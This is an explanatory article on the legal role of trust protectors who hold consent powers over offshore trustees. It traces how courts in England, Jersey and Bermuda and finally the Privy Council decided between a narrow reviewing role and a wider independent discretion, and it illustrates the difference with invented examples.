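# What a trust protector must decide when a trustee needs its consent

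## Trustees, protectors and the requirement of consent

A protector is a person, other than a trustee, who is given powers over a trust by its deed. Protectors are common in offshore trusts, which families set up in places such as Bermuda, Jersey and Guernsey while living elsewhere, usually with a local company as trustee. Often a protector's most important power is a consent power, under which the trustee may not take certain steps, such as paying out capital, unless the protector has first agreed in writing. Most deeds do not specify how the protector should decide whether to consent, and for several years judges in different places gave different answers.

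Suppose a businesswoman has put much of her wealth into a trust for her children and grandchildren. The trustee, a Jersey trust company, needs written consent from the protector, an old friend of hers, before it pays out capital. A grandson of nineteen asks for a large sum. The company looks into his circumstances, considers what the rest of the family may need, takes tax advice and decides to pay him. The payment is lawful, and another careful trustee might well have made it. The friend thinks it is far too much money for someone his age. May he refuse consent? Birt (2021) used a similar example in *In the Matter of the Piedmont Trust & Riviera Trust*, a judgment of the Royal Court of Jersey. In that example, the settlor does not want young grandchildren to have too much too early, and the trustee makes a generous payment that a court would be unlikely to call irrational.

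On one view, the friend must consent, because his only task is to check that the proposal is lawful and that reasonable, properly informed trustees could make it (the narrow role). On the other, he may judge the merits himself and refuse (the wider role). In March 2026 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, decided in favour of the wider role in *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)*. Lords Briggs and Richards (2026) gave the judgment of the five judges who heard the appeal (the Board). The Board held that the protectors of a group of family trusts, the X Trusts, could turn down a lawful proposal because they thought it a bad one.

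### How a discretionary trust works

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, transfers property to another, the trustee, who then owns it but must use it for the beneficiaries. The settlor sets the terms in a written deed. The trustee runs the trust day to day and, as owner, can vote or sell any shares held in the trust, but it may not keep any benefit for itself apart from its fees.

In a discretionary trust no beneficiary has a fixed share. The trustee chooses who in a class of people will receive something, how much they get and when. The class is often a whole family, including members not yet born. In these deeds, to "appoint" capital is to allocate part of the fund to a particular beneficiary. The trustee must give proper thought to everyone in the class, but it can then favour one person and leave out the others. Counsel in the X Trusts appeal called this an authority to discriminate,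 and Briggs and Richards agreed that trustees have it. So the cousins of the nineteen-year-old cannot complain merely because he gets money this year and they do not.

A trustee usually has a wide range of lawful decisions open to it. In the Piedmont Trust, a fund of about $35 million, the trustees first proposed to give each of three siblings 4.8 per cent and a little over a year later proposed 11 per cent. Birt approved the second proposal but remarked that some trustees might have decided differently. A trustee and a protector can disagree within that range without either breaking a rule, and the question of consent becomes difficult when they do.

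Fiduciary duty limits how such broad discretion may be used. A fiduciary holds a power for the sake of others and must use it loyally and only for the purpose for which the settlor gave it. Fiduciaries may not profit from their position or let their own interests conflict with those of the people they serve. According to Briggs and Richards, a person takes on these duties voluntarily by accepting the role.

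Every trustee is a fiduciary, but not every protector is. The Piedmont deed required the protector to act as a fiduciary. The deed of its sister trust, the Riviera Trust, had no such provision, but the Jersey court decided in 2015 that its protector was still a fiduciary. In the X Trusts, everyone accepted that the protectors were fiduciaries. Birt expressly left aside protectors who are not fiduciaries, and the question put to the Board also concerned only fiduciary protectors. A deed can try to release the protector from fiduciary duty, and the rulings on consent do not settle what happens then.

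Settlors often want to influence decisions after they have handed over their property. They usually do this through a letter of wishes, an informal statement of how they would like the trustee to run the trust. Trustees must take the letter into account, but it does not bind them. According to Birt, they must make up their own minds, and a court can quash their decision if they merely followed the letter. He also rejected an argument that trustees need objectively justifiable grounds to depart from a settlor's wishes, because that would lead to endless argument about whether the grounds were good enough.

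Such letters can conflict, as they did in the Piedmont Trust. The relative who had formally created the trust signed three of them. In the first, from 2000, the wish was that after the death of the father at the centre of the family, the fund should go in three equal parts to the families of his two sons and his daughter, with the grandchildren receiving the last of their shares at forty. The second, from 2006, was broadly similar. By the third, in July 2010, the father and the daughter had fallen out, and the fund was to be split in half between the two sons' children, with no mention of the daughter or any child of hers. The trustees gave the third letter no weight, and Birt thought them right, because the father's feelings had greatly influenced it. A protector who wants to respect the settlor's wishes may also have to decide which wishes to respect.

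### Why settlors appoint protectors

Trusts in the United Kingdom rarely have protectors. English settlors have sometimes given people other than the trustees some control over what the trustees do, as in a reported tax case from 1949, but the modern office of protector developed offshore. Practitioners who have written on the subject agree that it became common there from the mid to late 1980s.

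Settlors of offshore trusts appoint protectors because the trustee is usually remote from the family. A settlor who makes a trust at home can act as a trustee or choose a relative, friend or long-standing adviser who knows the family. This is not usually possible offshore, where the family seldom has any personal connection with the island whose law it has chosen. The trustee will normally be a local trust company that knows little about the family, and the settlor may have picked it on an adviser's recommendation without ever meeting anyone who works there. A protector who is closer to the family can check what the company does with its very wide powers. Ian Kawaley, the Bermudian judge who first heard the X Trusts case, also saw protectors as a "communications bridge" between beneficiaries and remote trustees.

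The history of the X Trusts follows this pattern closely. In 1989 and 1990 Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of these trusts. The beneficiaries lived in England and hardly knew the new trustees, and around early 1991 the family and its advisers began to consider protectors. The protector provisions went into the deeds in the early to mid-1990s, as part of a scheme called Operation Protector.

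The protector is more like a trusted friend in some trusts than in others. The first protector of the Piedmont Trust was the father. After he resigned and the family failed to agree on a successor, the court appointed a professional company. The X Trusts have also had Jersey companies as protectors. Such a company may still be closer to the family than the trustee is, and the parties to the X Trusts case agreed that protectors in general may be. But its value must lie at least partly in its professional judgment, which the trustee also provides.

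### What powers protectors hold

Briggs and Richards thought it impossible to define the powers that a settlor may give a protector, because the powers vary from one trust to the next. Trusts often require the protector's consent to appointments of capital. Protectors may also have the power to direct or veto the appointment and removal of trustees, and may have similar powers over who joins or leaves the class of beneficiaries, what information beneficiaries receive and changes to the trust's governing law. Some trusts require the protector's consent to dealings with particular investments, which is less common but not rare.

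The protector can use some of these powers alone. The protectors of the X Trusts, for example, can remove and replace the trustees in an emergency, and they decide whether there is one. A consent power works differently because the trustee has to make a proposal first. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man appeal from the 1990s, one of the judges said that the initiative lies with the trustee, who may put proposals to the protector for agreement or refusal. The protector has nothing to decide until the trustee makes a proposal, and if the protector agrees, the act is still the trustee's.

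The title "protector" does not determine how its holder should use any of these powers. Drafters adopted it as a convenient label, and the courts have not attached a standard set of duties to it. A trustee, by contrast, has duties that courts have developed over centuries, and these can apply even when the deed says little about them. Statutes help mainly by ruling something out. Under Guernsey's trusts law of 2007, as the offshore law firm Carey Olsen explains, a person does not become a trustee by holding a power of consent or by giving consent under it. This rule does not settle what the person should consider before consenting.

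### What a consent clause looks like

Two clauses will come up repeatedly. The first is clause 1(a) of the first schedule to the Piedmont deed, the central clause of the trust, which gives the trustees their power to distribute money. They hold the fund and its income for any one or more of the beneficiaries, excluding the others if they like, in whatever shares and on whatever conditions they choose by deed before a fixed end date. The choice is in their absolute discretion, but a parenthesis after the word "Trustees" requires them to act "with the written consent of the Protector". Similar words qualify the trustees' other powers to distribute, so they need the protector's consent to pay out income as well as capital.

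The drafter of the X Trusts instead put the protectors in a separate schedule. Under paragraph 2, the trustees must obtain the protectors' written consent before using any power to appoint, distribute or pay any part of the fund to a beneficiary. If an appointment of capital requires the trustees' own consent, they must also obtain the protectors' agreement before they consent.

Paragraph 3 is about investments. It covers "Specified Securities", meaning shares in a company that the judgment calls OpCo, together with any other securities that the protectors choose to add. Without prior written consent in each case, the trustees may not

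- sell, charge, exchange, transfer or otherwise deal with these securities,
- agree to anyone else's dealing with them where the trustees' agreement is necessary, or
- use the votes attached to them, or take or omit any step in relation to those votes.

The X Trusts together own a large holding in OpCo. The shares carry more influence if all the trustees vote the same way, which is probably why the family wanted a single body to oversee them.

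The Piedmont clause grants the trustees a power on condition of consent, while the X Trusts schedule forbids them to use, without consent, powers granted elsewhere in the deed. In practice, the trustee cannot make a payment under either without written consent. Both specify which acts need consent and require it in writing, but neither sets a test for the protector to apply, lists things to consider or specifies whether the protector must have a reason for refusing. Birt found nothing that helped in either of the deeds before him.

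According to the expert evidence in the X Trusts case, the consent wording was standard and in common use when the deeds were made. Briggs and Richards treat silence about the protector's role as typical of offshore settlements, although a settlor is free to spell the role out. The dispute within one very rich family therefore mattered to many other families.

### The courts

The X Trusts alone involve three legal systems. Their trustees are in Bermuda, and English law governs some of the trusts, Bermudian law governs others and Jersey law governs one. Judges in several jurisdictions have therefore had reason to consider protectors, and it helps to know how their courts relate to one another.

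In England a case of this kind begins in the High Court, and appeals go to the Court of Appeal and then to the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom. In Jersey and Guernsey it begins in the island's Royal Court. In Bermuda it begins in the Supreme Court, which is not the highest court there despite its name. Jersey, Guernsey and Bermuda each have their own court of appeal, and final appeals from all three go to the Privy Council in London. The Privy Council's *Role of the JCPC* sets out the court's jurisdiction place by place.

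The Privy Council usually consists of judges who also sit in the UK Supreme Court, but it is not a court of any part of the United Kingdom. Neuberger (2016) explained in *Willers v Joyce* that English judges do not have to follow its decisions, though they normally will unless a higher English court has decided otherwise.

The barristers' chambers 4 Stone Buildings (2026) noted in *Privy Council judgment on the role of a protector in offshore trusts* that, before 2026, judgments in England and Jersey had favoured the wider role and the courts in Bermuda had not. The Privy Council decided an appeal from Bermuda. Both sides accepted that a settlor can choose either role for a protector, so the judges had to work out from the wording of the deeds which role these settlors had chosen.

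## The two tests a protector might apply

English courts have advised trustees on their decisions for centuries. The lawyers who framed the dispute about protectors took the narrow role almost word for word from the test those courts use, so this section starts with that test.

### How a court reviews a trustee's decision

A trustee that fears a later claim can ask a court about a decision before carrying it out. *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn* (Matthews, 2026), a High Court judgment about the family trusts of the Longleat estate, traces the practice to a case of 1675. Until Parliament created a cheaper route in 1859, trustees could get an answer only by starting a full lawsuit over the administration of the trust, which was slow and ruinously expensive.

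Judges now sort these cases into four categories, named after *Public Trustee v Cooper*, a 1999 High Court decision. Hart, the judge in that case, took them from an unreported 1995 ruling by Robert Walker, as Binnington recounts in *From Bishops To Blessings*. Jersey's Royal Court adopted them in *Re S Settlement*, published on jerseylaw.je.

In category 1 the court decides whether the trustees have the power to do what they propose, usually by interpreting the deed or a statute. In category 2 nobody seriously doubts the power, and the trustees have decided how to use it, but the decision is so important that they want the court's approval first. This is called a blessing application. According to Binnington, the obvious occasions for one are the sale of a major asset or of a controlling interest in a family business. In category 3 the trustees surrender their discretion, and the judge makes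 the decision for them. The court accepts a surrender only for a good reason, and the passage quoted in *Re Egerton Trust Retirement Benefit Scheme* gives honest deadlock among the trustees as one. Category 4 covers trustees who have already acted and now face a challenge to what they did.

The Longleat case shows how categories 1 and 2 can arise from the same plan. A surrogate mother in America gave birth to the Marquess of Bath's second son, Henry, and the deeds use old legal definitions of "child" that may leave him out. The trustees want to give the marquess a right to add Henry to the beneficiaries, using a power they can use only "for the benefit of" the marquess. Matthews treated the legal meaning of "for the benefit of" as a category 1 question, and whether it was proper to use the power this way on these facts as a category 2 question.

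On a blessing application, Jersey's courts ask three questions, which Birt took from an earlier decision of the island's Court of Appeal:

- Did the trustee reach its decision in good faith?
- Could a reasonable trustee, properly instructed, have reached that decision?
- Did an actual or potential conflict of interest vitiate the decision, that is, spoil it?

The words "properly instructed" matter because a court looks at how trustees reached a decision as well as at the decision itself, and it looks more closely when the decision is difficult. When the Piedmont trustees first asked for approval, in May 2021, it emerged at the hearing that the daughter and her child, who lived in the UK, might owe substantial tax on their shares, and that the trustees had taken no UK tax advice. Birt adjourned the case until they had. The advice put the daughter's bill at about $499,000, and her child's at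 about $795,000 if the money went to the child directly. The trustees considered this, kept the same percentages and won approval in July.

The same case also raised the question about conflicts. The daughter said that the trustees had missed a chance to reduce the UK tax a few years earlier. Her brothers' side of the family might sue them if they now gave her extra to cover the tax, and she might sue if they didn't. She argued that the trustees were in effect choosing who would sue them, so they should surrender the decision to the court. Birt disagreed because it had never occurred to the trustees that the brothers' side might have a claim, so the supposed conflict could not have influenced them.

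English courts ask almost the same questions. Matthews says the court must be satisfied that the trustees actually formed the opinion that they should act as proposed, that a reasonable body of trustees who understood the power could have formed that opinion, and that no conflict of interest invalidated it. He adds that the court need not find that the trustees reached the "best" or the "right" decision.

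*Denaxe Ltd v Cooper* (2023), a case about court-appointed receivers, has made the English position a little less certain. A blessing is valuable because it stops beneficiaries from later suing the trustees over the decision. The Court of Appeal attributed this protection to issue estoppel, the rule that a party cannot reopen a point a court has already decided against it. Matthews thought that judges might therefore have to be positively satisfied that a proposal is for the beneficiary's benefit, which would bring category 2 closer to category 3. He had heard no argument on the point and left it open. For now, the better guide is *Wythe v Zavos* (2024), in which the High Court still asked only whether the trustees' decision was rational and within their powers.

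Courts hold back in this way because, as Birt explained, the settlor chose a particular person or company as trustee and gave the discretion to them, not to the court. A judge who decided the whole matter again would in effect become the trustee. Trustees are also usually much better placed than a court to know what is best for the beneficiaries, a practical reason given in the passage quoted in *Re Egerton*.

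The result can be hard on a family. In the Piedmont case, the sons and their adult children disliked the final split and wanted the trustees to return to an earlier proposal. But they conceded that a reasonable trustee could have chosen the final split, so their preference for the earlier proposal could not help them.

### The narrow role and the wider role

The trustees of the X Trusts asked the Bermuda court which of two descriptions fitted their protectors, or whether the protectors had "some other" role, in a request that Briggs and Richards reproduce.

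In the wider role, the protectors are "to exercise an independent discretion as to whether or not to give consent". They must take relevant considerations into account and disregard irrelevant ones. They may withhold consent even from a proposal that a reasonable body of properly informed trustees was entitled to decide on. That entitlement is "a relevant factor, but not the only relevant factor".

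In the narrow role, the protectors check only whether the proposal is one "which a reasonable body of properly informed trustees is entitled to undertake". If it is, they must consent.

The narrow role is recognisably the category 2 test, applied by a protector instead of a judge. Counsel for the adult grandchildren in the Piedmont case argued that a protector's job was the same as the court's on a blessing application. Good faith and conflicts of interest are not in the formula, but they hardly need to be, because trustees who act in bad faith, or whose own interests have swayed them, are not doing something they are entitled to do.

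A protector with the wider role may withhold consent to a proposal he finds reasonable, whereas one with the narrow role must give it. In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021), the judge, Kawaley, described the narrow role as "merely a discretion" to ensure that the trustees' decision is valid and rational. Briggs and Richards said that it is not discretionary. This seems more accurate, because a narrow-role protector needs judgment to decide whether a proposal is within the limits, but then has no choice about whether to consent.

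A protector in either role can be said to protect someone. Briggs and Richards describe the narrow role as a guard against unlawful conduct by trustees. A protector with the wider role can also guard the family against payments that are lawful but "stray unacceptably far from the family's general expectations".

A settlor could in principle go further and have the protector decide the whole matter afresh, as if he were the trustee, and consent only to what he would have done himself. Judges do much the same in category 3, where the trustees have given up the decision and must make a positive case for what they want. No court has adopted this as the default role of a protector with a consent power, and Birt, who favoured the wider role, firmly rejected it. In his view, a protector who will consent only to the decision he would have made himself is not using his power for its intended purpose.

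People can easily confuse a wider-role protector with one who decides afresh, because both consider the merits. The wider-role protector considers whether the trustee's particular proposal should go ahead, whereas a protector deciding afresh considers what the best decision would be and treats the trustee's proposal as one option among many.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a trust holds £10 million for about a dozen relatives. One of them, Maya, is 21 and asks for £1.5 million to buy a half share in a friend's restaurant business. Accountants examine the business for the trustee and find it sound. The trustee, which has no interest of its own in the business, takes tax advice, considers what the other relatives are likely to need, and decides to pay. The deed requires the protector's written consent. The protector, who has known Maya all her life, thinks £300,000 would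 be wiser, because Maya could buy a small stake with it and find out whether she likes the trade.

| Who is deciding | What they ask | What they do about the £1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A court, on a blessing application | Did the trustee decide in good faith and without a vitiating conflict of interest, and could a reasonable, properly instructed trustee have decided this? | Approves it. The sum that the judge would have chosen does not matter. |
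| A protector with the narrow role | Could reasonable, properly informed trustees make this payment? | Must consent, although he would prefer £300,000. |
| A protector with the wider role | Taking everything relevant into account, should this payment go ahead? | May consent or refuse. He may explain his worries but may not insist on £300,000. |
| A protector deciding afresh | What would I pay Maya if I were the trustee? | Refuses, and will agree only to £300,000. |

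The protector holds the same opinion in all three of his rows, but his role determines what he may do about it. With the narrow role, his knowledge of Maya counts only if it shows that the trustee has missed something or gone beyond what any reasonable trustee would do. For example, he might know that she has serious debts she did not mention. It is not enough to know that she is impulsive and would probably do better with less.

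The wider role does not oblige the protector to refuse. Birt thought that a protector would often find that he should consent to a payment because it benefits one or more of the beneficiaries, even if as trustee he might have chosen something he considered more beneficial. So the protector might decide that £1.5 million is more than he would have given but that the business is sound, Maya is keen and the other relatives will still have plenty. Or he might decide that it is far too much for a 21-year-old to put into one venture, and refuse. The trustee cannot then make the payment, and Maya does not get £300,000 instead, because the protector has no power to pay her anything. The trustee might come back with a proposal for £800,000, and the protector could consent to that even though it is still well above his own figure.

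Something similar happened in the X Trusts, where far more money was involved. In October 2020 the Supreme Court of Bermuda approved the trustees' preliminary plan to divide the funds unequally between two branches of the family, because it considered an unequal division rational. The protectors were already inclined to refuse consent, partly because they thought the division unfair. The judge and the protectors could both be right, because they were answering different questions.

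### When the proposal is irrational

In a variation on this example, the accountants report that the restaurant business is insolvent and that Maya's £1.5 million would go straight to its creditors. The trustee reads the report and decides to pay anyway.

A court would not bless this payment, because no reasonable trustee would make it. A protector with the narrow role would have to refuse consent for the same reason. One with the wider role should refuse too, even though the formula put to the Bermuda court, read very literally, would let him weigh the reasonableness of the trustees' decision as a factor and still consent. According to Birt, a protector's own decision must be one that a reasonable protector could make, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable protector agreeing to this payment. A paid professional who did agree might also be liable for carelessness, since Briggs and Richards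 thought that such protectors would probably have to act with reasonable care and skill.

A protector deciding afresh would not pay the £1.5 million either, but he would still have to decide what, if anything, to do for Maya instead. The court and the other two protectors can leave that decision to the trustee.

The choice between the narrow and wider roles therefore matters only for proposals that would pass the court's test. A wider-role protector can stop payments that a narrow-role protector would have to allow, but the wider role does not let anyone approve a payment that no reasonable trustee would make.

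### Two bands of permissible decisions

A protector with the wider role must also act within limits. Birt held that a protector must act in good faith in the best interests of the beneficiaries. Like a trustee, he must consider what is relevant, ignore what is not and make "a decision which a reasonable protector could arrive at", although the decision must still be his own. The trustee and the protector therefore each have a range of permissible decisions, and a refusal can fall outside the protector's range just as a payment can fall outside the trustee's.

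The trustee's band is a range of things it might do with the money. Suppose the restaurant business is sound again, and reasonable trustees could pay Maya anything from nothing to £2 million. The protector's band is simpler, because at the end of any discussion he can only consent or refuse. For some proposals only one of those answers is reasonable, and for others both are.

If the trustee proposed to pay £20,000 for a catering course that Maya plainly needed, a reasonable protector would probably have to agree. He would have to refuse a payment of £3 million, which is outside the trustee's band. At £1.5 million, sensible protectors who had read the same papers could disagree, and either answer would be permissible. A narrow-role protector, by contrast, must consent to any payment up to £2 million and refuse anything above it.

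The reason for a refusal matters as well as the size of the payment. The protector may refuse the £1.5 million because he thinks Maya is too young to manage it, but he would be misusing his power if he refused because he wanted to buy the half share himself, because he disliked her friend, or without having looked at the accountants' report.

The idea of a separate band for the protector rests more on Birt's judgment than on the Privy Council's. Briggs and Richards do not explicitly state a "reasonable protector" test, but rely on the ordinary duties of a fiduciary and the duty of care that professionals probably owe. The description of the wider role put to the Bermuda court also requires protectors to take relevant considerations into account and disregard irrelevant ones. Together, these duties would rule out the bad refusals in Maya's case. They may give slightly more latitude than Birt's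 test to a protector who is loyal, careful and well informed but reaches an answer that nobody else would.

Two bands also make deadlock possible. The trustee may be entitled to propose £1.5 million and the protector entitled to refuse it, and Birt accepted that such conflicting decisions could both be rational. A trustee that thinks a refusal irrational may ask the court to overturn it, but, as on a blessing application, the judge will not ask whether £1.5 million was the right sum for Maya.

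## The cases from 2020 to 2026

The lawyers in these cases found no court decision before November 2020 on whether a protector with a consent power has the narrow role or the wider one. Five courts then decided the question in less than six years, three of them in the same litigation.

### England, November 2020

Master Shuman, a judge ranking below the full High Court judges, gave the first ruling, *PTNZ v AS*, in the English High Court on 18 November 2020. A trustee had asked the court to bless some of its decisions, and there was a dispute about a protector who had taken office in October 2019. Shuman had to consider whether his appointment was valid, whether the trustee needed his consent to those decisions, and whether to restrict his part in the blessing hearing. The Supreme Court of Bermuda later quoted her judgment at length because nobody could find another on the subject at that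 point.

The trustee could not distribute capital, add or remove beneficiaries or vary the trusts without this protector's written consent. The deeds let the protector use his powers even when he had a personal interest in the outcome, which a fiduciary normally may not do. The trustee argued that the protector was still a fiduciary, which the protector denied. Shuman left the question open. She had an undertaking about how the protector would use his power, and both sides accepted that he could not use it for a purpose the settlor had not intended. Her ruling is therefore an awkward precedent for the later cases, in which everyone agreed that the protectors were fiduciaries.

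Shuman saw two possibilities. Either the protector held "effectively a joint power" with the trustee, so that he could refuse even a reasonable proposal, or he had a power of review like the court's on a blessing application. Nobody at the hearing wanted to argue for the power of review. Because the trustee was neutral, Shuman asked its barrister, Wilson, to put that case to help her. He did, but made clear that he was not adopting it. Both sides agreed that no direct authority existed on the point.

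The protector's barrister, Hubbard, relied on *Re Forster's Settlement*, a 1942 case. The trustees wanted to advance capital to three children, but they needed the written consent of the former wife of the children's father. She had since married an Austrian, and she became an enemy alien when war broke out. If she was still alive, she was somewhere in Germany or Austria. The judge would not let the trustees go ahead without her consent. *Forster* shows how firmly a court will hold trustees to a consent requirement, but because nobody had been able to ask her, it is not much help on the grounds for refusing consent.

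Shuman decided that the protector had a joint power and could use his own discretion. She meant what later judges call the wider role, but "joint" was a poor choice of word because it makes a protector sound like an extra trustee. Supporters of the wider role have since argued for it without using that word. Birt treated the protector's decision as separate from the trustee's, and both branches of the X family accepted on appeal that their protectors did not share the trustees' powers.

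### The dispute over the X Trusts

The X Trusts together hold assets worth billions of pounds. Elizabeth Gloster, who gave the lead judgment on the appeal from the Supreme Court of Bermuda, counted 73 trusts with the disputed protector clauses. English law governs 51 of them, Bermudian law governs 21, and Jersey law governs one of relatively small value. The settlors included a businessman, whom the judgments call Mr X, and two of his sisters. Mr X founded OpCo, now a large listed company. His son's family is the A branch and his daughter's family is the B branch. The "A and 6 others" who brought the Privy Council appeal belong to the B branch, not the A branch.

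Operation Protector, the scheme that brought in the protectors, had three stages. The trustees of 49 trusts first amended the deeds to add protector clauses. The trustees of six more trusts then replaced older protector clauses with the new ones, and 18 later trusts had similar clauses from the start. So in 55 of the 73 trusts, the trustees rather than a settlor introduced the consent requirement. The planners wrote that they wanted "stability, continuity and coherence" in running the trusts over the long term. According to Gloster, there was also evidence that some family members wanted their trusted advisers to have some control over the offshore trustees, but the A branch disputed whether a court could take it into account.

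The dispute goes back to 2017, when the trustees produced proposals for the future of the trusts. The final proposals were to divide everything between the two branches, starting from two-thirds for the A branch and one-third for the B branch. On 22 June 2020 the trustees asked the Supreme Court of Bermuda to approve the outline so that they could work out the details. The B branch opposed this, and in August the protectors told everyone that they would probably refuse consent.

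Briggs and Richards summarise the protectors' three objections. The protectors thought it unclear whether the trustees meant the division to be revocable. They also thought the OpCo shares might lose value unless the shareholders could agree to coordinate their votes and to offer shares to one another before selling to outsiders. Finally, they thought the division unfair. Gloster describes the protectors as even firmer, saying they would not agree to any division and would have rejected the two-to-one starting point even if they had.

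The complaint about fairness depended most on the wider role. A protector with the narrow role could probably have insisted on knowing whether the division was revocable, since trustees who are unclear about this are not well informed. He could also have asked whether the trustees had properly considered the risk to the OpCo shares. But if a reasonable trustee could choose an unequal division, the protector could not refuse consent just because he preferred an equal one.

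Kawaley approved the outline on 23 October 2020, though he sympathised with the B branch's "intuitive conviction that inequality is inequitable". The trustees undertook not to spend much on the next phase until a court had decided what the protectors could do, and on 20 January 2021 they asked Kawaley to decide that question.

The A branch was content with the plan's main elements and argued for the narrow role, which would make it hard for the protectors to stop the plan. The B branch wanted the trustees to change course and argued for the wider role. The trustees and the protectors were formally neutral, but Gloster noted that the protectors' submissions on appeal supported the B branch. This is not surprising, because the protectors had assumed from the start that they could judge the plan on its merits.

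### Bermuda, September 2021

Kawaley heard four days of argument in July 2021 and gave judgment on 7 September. Each family branch and the protectors called an expert on whether the consent clauses were in standard form in the mid-1990s, and whether the wider role would have caused more concern about UK tax at the time. He found the tax evidence inconclusive and decided the case mainly on the deeds and the legal writing about protectors.

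The judge held that the protectors had the narrow role. He accepted that the consent clauses, read literally and on their own, gave the protectors a veto, but he thought the deeds as a whole made them watchdogs over how the trustees used their powers.

By then the narrow role was, in his words, "on the home stretch" with only *PTNZ* left to overcome. He gave three reasons for not following it: the deeds in *PTNZ* seemed to give the protector wider powers, Shuman had not considered the books and cases on protectors that counsel had shown him, and nobody had seriously argued the other side. The last two are fair criticisms of *PTNZ*. The first depends on how one reads the X Trusts deeds, and Briggs and Richards later found nothing in them that supported the narrow role. English law governs most of the X Trusts, so it is a little odd that he gave so little weight to the only English decision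 on the question. But a master's ruling did not bind a Bermudian judge, and counsel assumed that all three legal systems would interpret the deeds in fundamentally the same way.

The A branch argued in the alternative that, if the clauses did create the wider role, the trustees who introduced them in the 1990s had exceeded their powers, because such powerful protectors could not benefit the beneficiaries. Kawaley did not need to decide this but would have rejected the argument. A settlor could certainly give protectors the wider role, and he saw no good reason why a settlor could not authorise the trustees to do so on the settlor's behalf.

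The formal order followed on 22 November. It added to the narrow test that the trustees had put to the court by requiring the protectors to be satisfied that a proposal was "a proper exercise of the power". These words make it clearer that a protector with the narrow role may also stop the trustees from making a payment for an improper purpose.

### Jersey, October 2021

Meanwhile, the Royal Court of Jersey was considering the same question without knowing about the Bermuda case. Birt sat with two jurats, who are lay members of the court, and heard the Piedmont and Riviera application in May and July 2021, before and after the hearing in Bermuda. On 26 July the court announced that it approved the trustees' final division of the money, and it gave its reasons later.

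By then the protector had agreed to the final division, so Birt had no refusal to uphold or overturn. The argument was about an earlier proposal, from November 2019, to which the protector had been unwilling to consent. It would have given each of the six adult grandchildren 11.5 per cent of the Piedmont Trust, compared with 9 per cent in the final division. The grandchildren criticised the protector's conduct and argued for the narrow role, under which it would have had to consent to the 2019 proposal if that proposal was rational.

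Birt had "no hesitation" in rejecting this argument and held that the protector had the wider role. None of the lawyers at the hearing knew of any ruling on how a protector should decide whether to consent, so neither side could rely on *PTNZ*.

The court sent the parties a draft judgment on 28 September. Christie, who represented the protector, replied that Kawaley had decided the same point the opposite way three weeks earlier. None of the parties asked for another hearing, but Birt still reconsidered his decision. He published the judgment on 5 October with a postscript explaining why he had not changed it.

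In the postscript, Birt acknowledged that Kawaley had heard much more detailed argument than he had. But he thought that the consent clauses in the two sets of deeds were not materially different, so he said openly that he disagreed with Kawaley. He could have tried to avoid a conflict between the two courts by relying on the fact that the Piedmont and Riviera deeds gave the protector an indemnity and the X Trusts deeds did not, a difference on which Kawaley had placed some weight. Birt had not seen the judgment in *PTNZ* and accepted that it could not carry great weight, although he found it interesting that the only earlier decision supported his view.

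This postscript makes *Piedmont* a stronger precedent, because Birt kept to his view after reading a long judgment against it. However, he did not hear counsel on that judgment, and the protector in *Piedmont* had already consented.

Because the courts disagreed, a protector with a consent clause in the usual form might have to approve a payment in Bermuda that it could refuse in Jersey. The barrister Grant (2022), in *The protectors power of consent an evolving concept*, thought the conflicting decisions left protectors unsure how to approach a request for consent, and hoped an appeal court would consider the point.

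### Bermuda, February 2023

The B branch had already appealed. Gloster, Christopher Clarke and Maurice Kay heard the appeal over three days in June 2022. The B branch argued, among other things, that Kawaley had been wrong to distinguish *PTNZ*. The A branch defended his ruling and added that trustees and protectors have such different functions that the clauses could only give protectors the narrow role.

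The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in a judgment first dated 17 February 2023 and revised on 23 February, the date the Board uses. Briggs and Richards recount that Gloster saw the normal protector as a watchdog, whose role a settlor could widen only with clear language. She also held that Birt had decided *Piedmont* wrongly. She thought he had underrated what a protector could do in the narrow role and given too little weight to the risk of deadlock. Kay and Clarke agreed with her judgment, and Clarke added a short one of his own.

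This appeal ruling did not produce the certainty Grant had hoped for. Bermuda's Court of Appeal has no authority over Jersey's courts, so the two islands still had opposite rules, and Bermuda's now came from a more senior court. Only the Privy Council could settle the matter for both.

### The Privy Council, March 2026

Briggs and Richards gave judgment on an appeal that began on 19 November 2024 and that the Board heard over two days in November 2025. The Board sat in private, which it very rarely does, to protect the family's children and avoid revealing market-sensitive information about OpCo. It published the judgment on 19 March 2026 because the question mattered to many other trusts. Jonathan Crow argued for the wider role on behalf of the B branch, and Brian Green argued for the narrow role on behalf of the A branch, as he had in both Bermuda courts. The trustees and protectors were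 again neutral, but their lawyers made submissions about how each role would work in practice.

The Board unanimously agreed that the appeal should succeed and that the protectors had the wider role. It thought the balance of the relevant factors was "overwhelmingly" in favour of this.

The Board was not persuaded by three older cases in which the Court of Appeal had found support. One was *Rawcliffe v Steele*, the Isle of Man appeal about whether a court could appoint a protector. In another, from 2012, beneficiaries asked the Royal Court of Jersey to remove a protector who saw himself as the guardian of the settlor's wishes. The third was a Bermuda case in which a protector, who was also the main beneficiary, refused to let another beneficiary see trust accounts. Briggs and Richards pointed out that nobody had argued about the narrow and wider roles in any of these cases. They thought the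 Bermuda case, which Kawaley had found highly persuasive, was if anything more consistent with the wider role.

They took *Piedmont* much more seriously, quoting it at length and saying that its deeds were not materially different from those of the X Trusts. They settled the dispute without mentioning *PTNZ*, the first decision in favour of the wider role.

The Board also had more commentary to consider than the first judges. In 2021 Kawaley thought the textbooks slightly favoured the narrow role. In 2026 Briggs and Richards listed six articles on the question, five of which supported the wider role. Some of the writers were not neutral. Christie, who had acted for the protector in *Piedmont*, wrote one of the five, and his opponent Renouf co-wrote the only article in favour of the narrow role.

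The Board's ruling left the protectors free to block the plan on the ground that a two-to-one division of the trusts was unfair, so the trustees would have to change it or persuade the protectors to accept it. The Board expressed no view on whether the family should divide the trusts that way, because nobody had asked it to. Briggs and Richards hoped that trustees and protectors would usually find common ground, but thought this appeared to be a case where they could not.

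| Court | Decision and date | Role chosen | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court, England | *PTNZ v AS*, 18 November 2020 | Wider | Persuasive only. The Board reached the same result without mentioning it. |
| Supreme Court of Bermuda | X Trusts, 7 September 2021 | Narrow | No longer good law after the Board's ruling. |
| Royal Court of Jersey | *Piedmont*, 5 October 2021 | Wider | The Board quoted it at length and chose the same role. |
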